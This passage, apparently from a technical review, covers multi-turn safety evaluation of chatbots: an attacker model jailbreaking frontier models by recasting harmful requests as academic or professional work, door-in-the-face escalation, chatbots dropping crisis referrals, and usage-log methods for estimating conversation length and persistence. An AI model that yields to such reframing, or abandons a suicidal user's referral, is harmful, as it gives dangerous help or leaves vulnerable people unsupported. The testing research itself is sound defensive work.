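Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, found almost the opposite pattern in larger models. The study used a version of Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned for the purpose, to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued each of five harmful aims once with each model, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten turns each. The same three models also graded every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a conversation counted as a failure once the median score reached 4.

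Four conversations failed, three of them in the first round, where the attacker presented the request as legitimate academic or professional work and all three graders gave the reply a 5. The fourth failed in round 2, after GPT-5.2 had refused and the attacker gave the same request a more innocent purpose. The other 11 ran for all ten rounds. Their scores varied at first and then settled between 1 and 2 by rounds 6 to 10, so if anything the refusals became firmer.

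Part of this pattern follows from the design. Each conversation stopped at its first failure, so the late rounds include only conversations in which the model had resisted so far, and the average score was bound to look better. That can't explain why scores also settled within the 11 conversations that lasted to the end. But those 11 are by definition the ones whose scores never rose to 4, so looking only at them will tend to show stability.

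Fifteen conversations are enough to show that current frontier models can fail on the first turn, but far too few to estimate how often. The observed failure rate is 27%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 55%. The sample is also too small to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of five conversations and the others in one each, so one fewer failure by Claude would have erased the difference. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges these limits, and had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them.

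The pilot does give some information about late failures. If one in ten conversations that get past round 2 failed by round 10, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing no failure among 11, so the pilot can't rule out a risk of that size. If half of them failed, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,000. These figures are rough because the 11 conversations share five aims. Still, the results make it unlikely that the frontier models were collapsing within ten rounds the way the small models did within six, at least under pressure from this attacker.

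### Simulated attackers that refuse or lose their aim

That last condition matters because a model looks safer than it is when the attacker fails to attack. Language models often refuse to write attacks. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests, which is why the attacker needed extra training. Even after that training, the attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini faced no attack in those rounds, so part of its apparent resistance was due to the attacker's refusals.

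Attacker models also drift from their goal. In earlier runs of up to 30 rounds, the attacker began to abandon its goal after about 15 rounds and to copy the target model's helpful tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to training on single-turn examples, which left the attacker unprepared for a context full of polite, cooperative text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy may worsen such drift in models that play people, since their training rewards socially desirable replies.

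The effect on a measured hazard can be large. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when a user presses it, regardless of the turn. If the attacker presses at every turn up to turn 15 but at only half of the later ones, the measured rate drops from 2% to 1% after turn 15, and the model appears to become more resistant even though it hasn't changed.

Owiredu-Ashley cut the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker never to compliment the model or mirror its tone. This limits the problem but leaves long conversations untested. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) instead has a separate model check each user message before it is sent. If the message has strayed from the assigned goal, the simulated user must write another, and after three failed attempts the conversation ends. But if firm refusals cause the attacker to stray, the conversations that end early will be those in which the tested model did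 best, and leaving them out will make it look worse than it is. Testers should therefore report how many conversations ended this way, and count failures per genuine attempt as well as per turn.

Salmani and Lewis's 51-turn conversations ran well past the point at which Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to drift, and their simulated users had no special training. The users' messages became milder after turns 15 to 20, which may be the same kind of drift. If so, a more determined user might have reduced the share of safe replies further.

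### Users who decline help

Users may persist without meaning harm. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies with a user who discloses suicidal thoughts and then turns down every suggestion of outside help. Clinicians on the team wrote 15 opening messages at three levels of severity: a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, and a stated intent to act. Each chatbot received each opening ten times, for 2,550 conversations in all.

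Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person, the user declined in fixed words, either asking to keep talking to the chatbot or rejecting the idea of talking to anyone else. This continued until the chatbot replied without a referral or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history for the rest of the conversation.

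All of the conversations contained a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply, so a single-turn test would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots. They differed widely after the user first refused the referral. The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

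It is tempting to read this as a ranking from worst to best, but other measures in the same study give a different order.

| Chatbot | Average refusals before referrals stopped (maximum 10) | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Replies after a refusal that offered to keep talking | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |
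| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped making referrals almost immediately, but it asked about the user's safety and usually brought up outside help again later. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral and hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. The percentages for replies after a refusal are not quite comparable, because the refusals stopped when the referrals did. They cover little more than one reply per conversation for Claude Opus 5.5 and nearly ten for Gemini.

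Nepal and colleagues consider it hard to justify a chatbot's decision to stop suggesting outside help after one refusal. They also found that the chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). That runs against the suicide prevention training given to laypeople, which aims to connect the person with help. But there is little reason to repeat the same suggestion to someone who has already refused it nine times. The training also teaches people to find out what is keeping the person from seeking help, and only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about this. Nobody has tested which response makes people more likely to seek help, so the researchers did not grade replies as right or wrong.

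The number of referrals therefore describes behaviour, and testers can't use it as a failure rate until they decide what the chatbot should do. That probably depends on severity. A chatbot that never mentions emergency help again is very hard to defend if the user has said that they will end their life today. If the user expresses a passive wish to be dead, the chatbot may be handling the conversation well when it drops the referral for a few turns, keeps asking about safety and returns to the referral later. The chatbots distinguished between these cases to some extent. They continued through an average of 1.26 more refusals after a statement of intent than after a passive wish, and made a new referral after the change of subject in 68.4% of conversations, compared with 40.0%. A grader should label referrals, safety questions and offers of support separately, so that clinicians can apply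 a rule to the whole conversation.

For all five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version stopped making referrals sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, the average fell by about half, which is another reason to test each new version. The user in these tests had no age or history and never explained or softened a refusal. The researchers used the chatbots through programming interfaces, without the instructions and extra safeguards that companies may add to their apps, so the apps may behave differently.

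### Why the studies disagree

Safety can decline within three turns. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations about medical ethics, with safety scored from 1 to 10. The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. The median is a poor summary, however, because the models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 9 throughout and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9, while several models with extra medical training fell below 4.

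This difference between models fits the contrast between the small models of Salmani and Lewis and the frontier models of *ADVERSA*, but size may not fully explain it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusing a request changes a model's next reply. Jordan gave nine commercial models a request designed to provoke a refusal, followed by a milder version of it. This had opposite effects on two leading models. Claude Opus 5 answered the milder request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after the larger request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

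The result also depended on what the user wanted. Jordan's main requests were for critical opinions about types of institution. With refused requests from public benchmarks, mostly for usable material such as instructions or code, none of the six models tested became significantly more compliant, and Claude Opus 5 became less compliant. In the Japanese benchmark, the user opens with a harmless question and makes an openly harmful request on the third turn. Scores would fall even if the model treated each message as it would in a fresh conversation, so they measure escalation more than persistence.

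The simulated users differed just as much. The Japanese benchmark and the suicide study used messages written in advance, which make comparisons fair but can't adapt to exploit a model's mistakes. In the other two studies, a language model wrote each message in response to the last reply. An adaptive attacker can find weaknesses that a script would miss, which raises the number of failures found, but it can also drift from its goal, which lowers that number.

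The studies also score replies differently. A reply with general but unusable information scores 3 in *ADVERSA* and counts as resistance, whereas a classifier with only two labels might call it unsafe. *ADVERSA* also stopped each conversation at the first failure, while Salmani and Lewis continued and counted every later unsafe reply. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves, testers would have to test small and frontier models with the same requests, attacker and grader, and continue every conversation to the same turn, even after a failure.

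## Measuring length, persistence and hostile intent in real use

In the tests described so far, the designers chose how long each conversation would last and how hard the user would push. To match real use, a developer has to measure both in usage records, and the results depend heavily on how the developer counts.

### Counting turns and conversations

Papers report conversation length in at least three units. *WildChat* (2024), a large collection of ChatGPT logs, counts a user message and the reply to it as one turn. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a median of 8 "turns" but counts single messages, so its median is about 4 turns by *WildChat*'s definition. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) counts pairs of a model's reply and the user's next message. A conversation of *n* turns contains *n* − 1 such pairs, so one-turn conversations drop out of the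 data, which raises the average for the rest.

The measured distribution of lengths also depends on whether the developer samples conversations or messages. In the invented profile used earlier, 90% of conversations last 2 turns, 9% last 20 and 1% last 200. The 200-turn conversations would make up about 36% of a random sample of turns, though they are only 1% of conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers personal ChatGPT accounts from July 2024 to September 2026, is a sample of messages, so it shows each topic's share of messages rather than its share of conversations. A developer who has only a sample of turns can correct for the overrepresentation of long conversations by weighting each turn by one divided by the length of its conversation.

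Next, the developer needs a rule for when a conversation ends. If a conversation is all the turns that share one context, a chat resumed after a week is still the same conversation. Many analysts would instead start a new session after, say, 30 minutes of silence. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT users took 26 minutes on average to answer a reply, even after excluding the longest 1% of gaps. An average that high almost certainly includes gaps of hours, so a 30-minute rule would split some long conversations into several short ones.

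Requests that come through a programming interface are harder to group into conversations. Each request normally contains the whole conversation so far, so a 200-turn chat leaves 200 requests of increasing length. Counting each request as a separate conversation would give 200 conversations instead of one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link such requests into sessions.

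Some conversations will still be open when the records end. The developer should select conversations by the date they started, because a sample of chats active on a given day contains too many long-lived ones. The open chats then count as censored, as in the Kaplan–Meier calculation, but with the end of the conversation as the event instead of a failure. Suppose that 1,000 conversations start in a month and 100 of them go past 20 turns. When the records end, 50 of those are still open at turn 21. Of the other 50, 45 ended before turn 100 and five went past it. Treating the open chats as finished gives 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, for conversations of more than 100 turns. The censored estimate is 10% (100 of 1,000) × 10% (5 of 50) = 1%. This assumes that the open chats will continue like the others. Because a user can always reopen a chat, the developer also has to choose how many days without activity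 count as an ending and check whether the choice changes the result.

A cap on conversation length has a similar effect. If a service stops every chat at 100 turns, its records show how many chats reached the limit but not how long they would have lasted, so any percentile that falls among those chats can only be reported as "100 or more". People who hit the limit may paste a summary into a new chat and carry on, which can be seen only if records are linked by user.

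### Why the mean is a poor summary

The invented profile has a mean of 5.6 turns, but a service where every conversation lasted five or six turns could have the same mean. The profile's 99th percentile is only 20 turns, so it also misses the 200-turn conversations, which accounted for between a third and four-fifths of the failures in the earlier calculation. A developer should therefore report the median and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, along with the numbers of conversations and users behind the highest figures.

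Estimating high percentiles takes a lot of data. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, about ten are longer than the true 99.9th percentile. By chance, that number could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 16, so the 95% interval for the percentile runs roughly from the length of the 17th-longest conversation in the sample to that of the 4th-longest. With 1,000 conversations, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no conversations from the longest 0.1%. These calculations assume that conversations are independent, so the uncertainty is larger if one heavy user supplied most of the long ones.

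### What public chat records show

Four public collections give a rough picture of chat lengths. *WildChat* contains logs from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try and compare 25 models without registering. Yan and colleagues searched internet archives for chats that users had published through a link, and found 142,808 from five services. Jin and colleagues paid 1,058 people to do two everyday tasks of their own choice with a chatbot.

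| Collection | Period or limit | Mean turns | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 1 million conversations | April 2023 to May 2024 | 2.52 | 1 |
| WildChat, 3.2 million conversations | Later release | 1.61 | 1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 2.0 | 1 |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 4.62 | 2 |
| ThoughtTrace | Ten minutes per task | 4.0 | 4 |

The shared chats also differ between services. The middle columns of the next table come from Yan and colleagues and cover all the conversations they collected. The last two columns come from Biswas and Lin's platform figures, converted into turns, and cover only English conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages.

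| Service | Mean, all chats | Median, all chats | Mean, chats with a follow-up | Median, chats with a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 2 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 1 | 12.2 | 4 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 2 | not included | not included |
| Grok | 3.69 | 1 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |

The two sets of figures are consistent, although they appear to conflict. The overall mean equals 1 plus the share of chats with a follow-up times the average number of further turns in those chats. For Gemini, 4.92 = 1 + share × 11.2, so about 35% of the shared chats had a follow-up. For ChatGPT, the share is about 57%. These estimates are rough because the two samples differ in language. They suggest that most people who shared a Gemini chat had asked one question, while a minority had talked for a long time. The Claude figures come from only 946 conversations.

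### Why figures for the same collection differ

WildChat alone has at least three published averages for conversation length. The paper that introduced it gives 2.52 turns, while Yan and colleagues list 1.61 for a later release three times as large. Biswas and Lin get 4.3 turns because their sample includes only English conversations from the United States and no one-turn chats. *Search Arena* (2025) puts the full dataset at 4.8 million conversations, so descriptions of the later data don't all cover the same records.

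Researchers also remove conversations that don't suit their question. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 1,039,785 WildChat transcripts, kept the 478,498 in English, and excluded immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing a sample of 100,000. That is sensible for a study of failures that users don't notice, but a tester who used the filtered sample to measure persistence or hostile intent would find very little of either, because the filter removed the conversations where they were most likely to appear.

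Privacy protection can also make the recorded conversations shorter on average. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, which long conversations are more likely to contain. If each turn independently had a 1% chance of containing some, removing every affected conversation would eliminate 2% of two-turn conversations and 87% of 200-turn conversations. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting only the personal details and keeping the rest of the text.

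### How each way of collecting chats affects length

Free access without registration attracts people who want to try something once. In an earlier collection of 33,000 chats with visitors' votes from the same comparison website, conversations averaged only 1.2 turns. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of nearly identical prompts in their data and suspect that scripts sent them. Someone with a paid account, saved files and a long chat history has little reason to move a big project to a research website, so free collections probably contain too few long conversations.

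Opt-in collection excludes people who don't want researchers to read their chats, and those chats may well include the long personal ones that matter most for safety. Yan and colleagues add that people who know they are being observed may behave better than usual. That is plausible, but the comparison with their own dataset, ShareChat, doesn't show it. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, where users knew about the logging, and 2.9% in ShareChat. People's choice of which chats to publish probably affects the data more than their awareness of being observed.

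Public sharing seems to favour longer chats, since few people would publish a link to a single routine question. ShareGPT, an older collection of shared conversations, averages 3.51 turns, also well above WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. However, part of ShareChat's higher average may come from newer models and different products. Sharing also leaves out conversations that people find embarrassing. If a user continues a chat after publishing the link, the published length is only a minimum.

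Unlike users of the free websites, few ThoughtTrace participants left after one question, because they had to complete a task. However, a timer disabled the input box after ten minutes. The researchers also asked participants to write down their thoughts, either during the chat or after the time ran out. The median of 4 turns fairly describes a short paid task, but the dataset provides no evidence about conversations that last all evening.

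### The missing tail

The most useful published figures on long chats come from *WildChat*, which found that 41% of conversations had more than one turn and 3.7% had more than ten. These figures show why testers can't extrapolate from short conversations. If users had the same 41% chance of continuing after every turn, only 0.41^10, or about 0.013%, of conversations would get past turn ten. The real share was more than 250 times as high. Extrapolating from the first ten turns also gives too low an estimate. From the second turn through the tenth, users continued after each turn about 77% of the time on average. At that rate, fewer than one conversation in a hundred billion would pass turn 100, yet Yan and colleagues found chats of several hundred turns in a sample of fewer than 150,000 conversations.

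Neither *WildChat*'s summary figures nor the tables in *ShareChat* include a 99th or 99.9th percentile for conversation length. Biswas and Lin say they did not estimate the tail because they had no platform-specific percentiles. The conversations are public, so anyone can calculate these percentiles, but the results would describe only people who used a free gateway or published their chats. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on real use and that the public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude use and Anthropic collected the data. A similar arrangement could produce length percentiles without giving outsiders access to anyone's chats.

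### Long turns in Claude Code

The best public evidence on how a tail behaves is Anthropic's data on how long single turns last in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic measured the time from when Claude starts working on a message to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was roughly stable, so a report that stopped at the 95th percentile would not have shown this increase.

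After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. A percentile can therefore change because new users differ from existing ones, even if nobody changes how they use the product.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user message led Claude to take about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. The report measures actions and words instead of durations, so it doesn't update the 99.9th-percentile duration. It also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic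 calls a substantial share of activity.

A typical Claude Code session has about as many turns as a ThoughtTrace chat, but the model does far more work in each Claude Code turn. Long turns also seem rarer as a share of turns than as a share of sessions. If sessions have four turns and none contains more than one long turn, one long turn in a thousand means that roughly one session in 250 contains one.

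### Measuring persistence after a refusal

A simple measure of persistence, which can be taken from logs, is the number of times a user tries again for the same aim after the model first refuses. The user might repeat or reword the request, argue, offer a new excuse, regenerate the reply, or open a new chat a minute later. Counting attempts across chats requires records linked by user, and a grader has to decide whether the aim is still the same. Developers should count persistence after refusals, redirections and disagreements separately, because insisting on a wrong date is different from insisting on instructions for a weapon.

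Raw counts have a flaw, because people stop asking once they get what they want. Suppose that a model refuses 100 users and 40 of them try again. It gives in to 20 of those and refuses the other 20, of whom ten try a third time. Only 10% of the original users made two further attempts. But half of those who met a second refusal kept going, so if the model had refused every time, we would expect 40% × 50% = 20% to do so. In general, if *c*₁ is the share who try again after one refusal, *c*₂ the share who try again after a second, and so on, the chance of at least *m* further attempts against a model that never gives in is

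*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

This is the Kaplan–Meier calculation again, with success as the censoring event. It assumes that the users who succeeded would have persisted as often as those who didn't. The *c* values are more useful than the raw counts for testing a new model, because a model that refuses more firmly will receive more third and fourth attempts than its predecessor.

I know of no shortcut around labelling refusals in this way.

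The closest published data come from Biswas and Lin, who used a language model to label whether users accepted an answer, asked for support for it, or challenged it in 489,283 exchanges from ShareChat and WildChat. After replies that contained refusal language, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.09 times as high as after other replies, controlling for topic, model and position in the conversation. Among people looking for information, it was 2.93 times as high. Refusals are therefore associated with more pushback, but these ratios don't show what share of users try again. The data exclude users who closed the chat after the refusal, and they include only replies with a claim the user could check, which a bare "I can't help with that" doesn't have.

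Biswas and Lin also found that after a challenge, 34.6% of the next user messages were challenges too, compared with 10.1% after an acceptance. To test whether the order of messages mattered, they shuffled the labels within each conversation, which keeps its total number of challenges the same. The gap shrank only from 24.6 percentage points to 18.3. About three-quarters of the gap therefore comes from differences between conversations, since some contain many challenges and most contain few. A simulation that gave every user the same chance of pushing back at each turn would produce too few very persistent users.

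Persistence looks rarer in *ThoughtTrace*, where only 2.9% of user messages retried or revised an earlier request, or about 4% excluding opening messages. Even dissatisfied users mostly built on the task instead of repeating it. The participants were paid and had ordinary tasks with ten minutes to finish, and the figure covers retries for any reason, so it doesn't show how people respond when a model refuses them something they badly want.

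Experiments show that people dislike refusals, but not how they react to them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 answers that were correct, false or, for some groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. The refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety, and the study measured satisfaction through ratings. A dissatisfied user might argue, rephrase or leave, and each reaction would affect the length of the conversation very differently.

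### Flagged messages and hostile intent

Public datasets usually measure misuse with a moderation tool, a classifier that flags sexual, violent, hateful or similar text. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's tool flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 conversations (5.4%). In ShareChat, it flagged 2.9% of user messages. These were spread over 6.8% of conversations, with about two flagged user messages in each on average. Detoxify, another classifier, flagged 9.7% of conversations, so the choice of tool alone raised the result by over 40%.

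The rate also varies with the model, even on one website, so a developer can't assume that another service's base rate will apply to its own. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak "attempt" if it contained any flagged user message. Attempts made up 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 5.0% with GPT-4 and 22.8% with Vicuna-33B, an open model that often produced sexual content. Users may have gone to the model most likely to comply, and the counts include duplicate prompts, so a few people could account for many of the attempts.

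A flag doesn't establish hostile intent. Under Zheng and colleagues' definition, a person who writes about wanting to hurt themselves would count as attempting a jailbreak. Novelists, content moderators and victims quoting abuse can also set off a flag. Some people who ask for forbidden output are only testing the system. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample of 998,481 agent actions were evaluations, but it can't confirm this from the records.

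Hostile users can also avoid flags by writing politely, as the simulated users in Salmani and Lewis's tests often did. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the moderation tool missed.

The size of the error can be large. Let *r* be the share of conversations with a flag, *s* the share of hostile conversations that the tool flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The true share of hostile conversations is then

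(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a tool for detecting hostile intent flags 3% of conversations and catches half of the hostile ones. If it never flags a harmless conversation, 6% of all conversations are hostile. If it wrongly flags 2.5% of the harmless ones, about 1% are hostile, and if it wrongly flags 2.9%, only 0.2% are. To find out which estimate is closest, people have to read whole conversations, both flagged and unflagged, and mark the aim of each as hostile, harmless or unclear. Forcing the unclear cases into one of the other two categories would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

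Developers are in the best position to measure length, persistence and hostile intent in real use, but their usage reports focus on other questions. OpenAI's Signals page breaks messages down by topic, region and age group, but does not give a rate of misuse. Anthropic's study of agents scored actions for risk from 1 to 10, which measures what could go wrong rather than what the user intended.

### Why three separate distributions are not enough

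Length, persistence and intent affect one another. Persistent users have longer conversations because each further attempt adds a turn. Hostile users may leave after one refusal or keep trying for an hour. A tester who knows only the overall distribution of each quantity can't tell which they do, and the difference can greatly change the forecast.

Suppose that 90% of conversations last 2 turns and 10% last 100, and that 2% of all conversations are hostile. Suppose also that the risk of failure per turn is 1 in 10,000 with an ordinary user and 1 in 100 with a hostile one. The table shows three ways the hostile conversations could be split between short and long ones while these totals stay the same.

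| Who has the long conversations | Hostile conversations of 100 turns | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile users | 0% of all conversations | 0.16% |
| Hostile and ordinary users equally often | 0.2% | 0.28% |
| All hostile users, and some ordinary ones | 2% | 1.37% |

The overall failure rate differs almost ninefold, although the length distribution and the share of hostile users are the same in every row.

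Public data only weakly indicate which row is closest to reality. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that adversarial and explicit prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M cluster early in the conversation, which would fit visitors who try a provocative request and leave. But the English conversations in that study average only 1.9 turns, so most messages come early anyway. The data also come from a model comparison website, where people testing models may behave differently from someone who needs a forbidden answer.

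Longer conversations are more likely to contain a flagged message simply because they contain more messages. If 3% of messages were flagged at random, 3% of one-turn conversations and 78% of 50-turn conversations would contain a flag, so hostile users would seem to talk for longer even if hostility and length were unrelated. A fairer comparison is whether conversations that open with a flagged request last longer than those that don't. This misses users who turn hostile later, but every conversation has only one opening message, so length can't distort the result.

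LMSYS-Chat-1M includes the moderation result for every message, so outsiders can already make that comparison for its visitors. To measure persistence too, someone would have to label the refusals and repeated attempts. For a current commercial service, only the developer has the records, and even a very large sample may contain few examples of the most important combinations. In a sample of a million conversations, the longest 0.1% would number 1,000. If 2% of those were hostile, the developer would have only 20 examples of how hostile users behave at that length.

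## Turning usage records into an operational profile

Once a developer has counted real conversations, someone has to decide which differences between them the test should preserve. The millions of conversations in a log all differ, so an operational profile has to group them into a list of classes short enough to test. Musa's 1993 method does this in five steps, starting with the people who buy a system and ending with the individual tasks it carries out.

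### Musa's five steps

| Step | What the analyst lists | Examples for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Groups that acquire the system and use it in similar ways | Individual subscribers, companies, schools |
| Users | Groups of people who operate it | Within a school, pupils and teachers |
| System modes | Ways of running it that change what people do with it | Text chat, voice, an agent with tools |
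| Functions | Tasks as the user sees them | Drafting a letter, fixing code, talking through a bad day |
| Operations | Tasks as the system carries them out, which testers can run | Conversations of more than 100 turns with no refusal |

At each step, the analyst also estimates each item's share of use within the group above it. Multiplying these shares gives the probability of each class. Suppose individual subscribers account for 80% of conversations, adults for 90% of those, text chat for 85% of the adults' conversations, and personal support for 3% of the text chats. Then adult subscribers seeking personal support by text account for 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.03, or about 1.8% of all conversations.

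Musa's concept of an operation needs the most adapting. In a StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when complete, such as processing a fax call. For a chatbot, the whole conversation is a better unit than a single reply. A single reply would fit the definition, but the reply at turn 150 depends on the 149 turns before it.

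*How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide on the method, lists external systems and the system itself, besides people, as possible initiators of operations. For a chatbot, these would be programs that call the model and scheduled tasks. They belong in a separate part of the profile, because a program that resends a request every minute isn't persistent in the way a person is.

Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives a worked example for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Fax calls make up 15% of operations, so they get 15% of the test cases. Recovery from a hardware failure has a probability of one in a million, so a suite of 500 tests allocated strictly by use would almost certainly not test it, although a failure there could be serious. Musa therefore allocates tests by both how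 often an operation occurs and how critical it is.

To estimate the shares, Musa recommends looking first at records from an earlier release or a similar system, which the business side of a company often has without the testers knowing. A new feature has no records of its own, so a developer adding voice or long-term memory to a chatbot would have to combine usage data with assumptions about intended use, much as Shukla, Carrington and Strooper do when they derive profiles for software components. The profile should then show which shares came from records and which from assumptions.

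### Usage as a Markov chain

A list of classes leaves out how a conversation gets from its first message to its last. *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Whittaker and Thomason, 1994) describes use as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. In a *Markov chain*, those probabilities depend only on the current state. To estimate them, a tester counts how often each move occurs in records of an earlier version and divides that count by the total number of moves out of the same state.

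In this invented chain for a chatbot, every conversation starts with "ask", and each visit to "ask", "follow up" or "push back" is one turn.

| Current state | Next: follow up | Next: push back after a refusal | Next: leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Follow up | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Push back | 20% | 50% | 30% |

To generate a conversation, a program draws a random number from 0 to 100 at each turn. After "ask", a number below 40 means the user follows up, a number from 40 to 45 means the user pushes back, and anything higher ends the conversation. TMAP's *Statistical usage, Operational profiles and Load profiles* describes a similar procedure, but the tester chooses the length of each test case. Here the chain must determine when each conversation ends, or the lengths will reflect the tester's choice instead of the users' behaviour.

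The average length follows from the table. Let *a*, *f* and *p* be the expected number of turns from "ask", "follow up" and "push back" onwards, counting the current turn:

*f* = 1 + 0.70*f* + 0.05*p*

*p* = 1 + 0.20*f* + 0.50*p*

*a* = 1 + 0.40*f* + 0.05*p*

The solution is *f* = 3.93, *p* = 3.57 and *a* = 2.75, so the average conversation lasts 2.75 turns. Following the probabilities turn by turn also gives the distribution of lengths, in which 55% of conversations last one turn, 11.5% last two, and 3.1% last more than ten.

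Those figures look reasonable, but under the chain fewer than one conversation in ten trillion would last more than 100 turns. The chance of continuing settles at about 74% per turn after the first few turns, so the chain has the same flaw as the constant-rate extrapolations from *WildChat*.

Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, recommend splitting a state when the user's next move depends on what happened earlier. For example, a tester could divide "follow up" into an ordinary state and a "settled in" state, which users have only a 1% chance of leaving on each turn. About 37% of the users who settle in would stay for more than 100 further turns. If 0.55% of conversations entered this state near the start, about 0.2% of all conversations would pass turn 100, and those would average roughly 200 turns. The tester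 would probably need another state to also match the number of conversations that last 31 to 100 turns. Poore and Trammell warn that testers have to manage this growth in the number of states.

Like the raw counts of repeated attempts in logs, the probability of pushing back depends on the model as well as the users. The 5% in the first row might come from a model that refuses 12.5% of opening requests and users who push back after 40% of those refusals. The tester should store the 40% and apply it whenever the new model refuses an opening request.

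When no usage data exist, Whittaker and Thomason, like Poore and Trammell, allow testers to make every move out of a state equally likely. Poore and Trammell call this mathematically neutral, but the result depends on how the tester draws the states. With three possible moves from "follow up", a user has a one in three chance of leaving. Splitting "follow up" in two reduces that to one in four and lengthens the conversations, even though the tester has no new information about users. Equal probabilities would also make users push back as often as they follow up, which is implausible for most chats.

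Whittaker and Thomason build a second chain from the tests as they run and measure how far it differs from the usage chain:

*D* = Σ *π*ᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂(*p*ᵢⱼ / *p̂*ᵢⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* in the usage chain, *p̂*ᵢⱼ is the share of such moves in the tests, and *π*ᵢ is the long-run share of time that the usage chain spends in state *i*. A value near zero means that the tests resemble the chain, but not necessarily that the chain resembles real use. With the four-state chatbot chain, the value could reach zero without the tests including a conversation of 100 turns, so testers should also compare the generated lengths with those in the logs.

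### Weighting by conversation or by turn

The next profile is also invented. It describes a chat service whose conversations average 5.0 turns.

| Length in turns | Share of conversations | Mean length | Turns per 100 conversations | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 60% | 1.4 | 84 | 16.8% |
| 3–10 | 30% | 5 | 150 | 30.0% |
| 11–30 | 8% | 17 | 136 | 27.2% |
| 31–100 | 1.8% | 50 | 90 | 18.0% |
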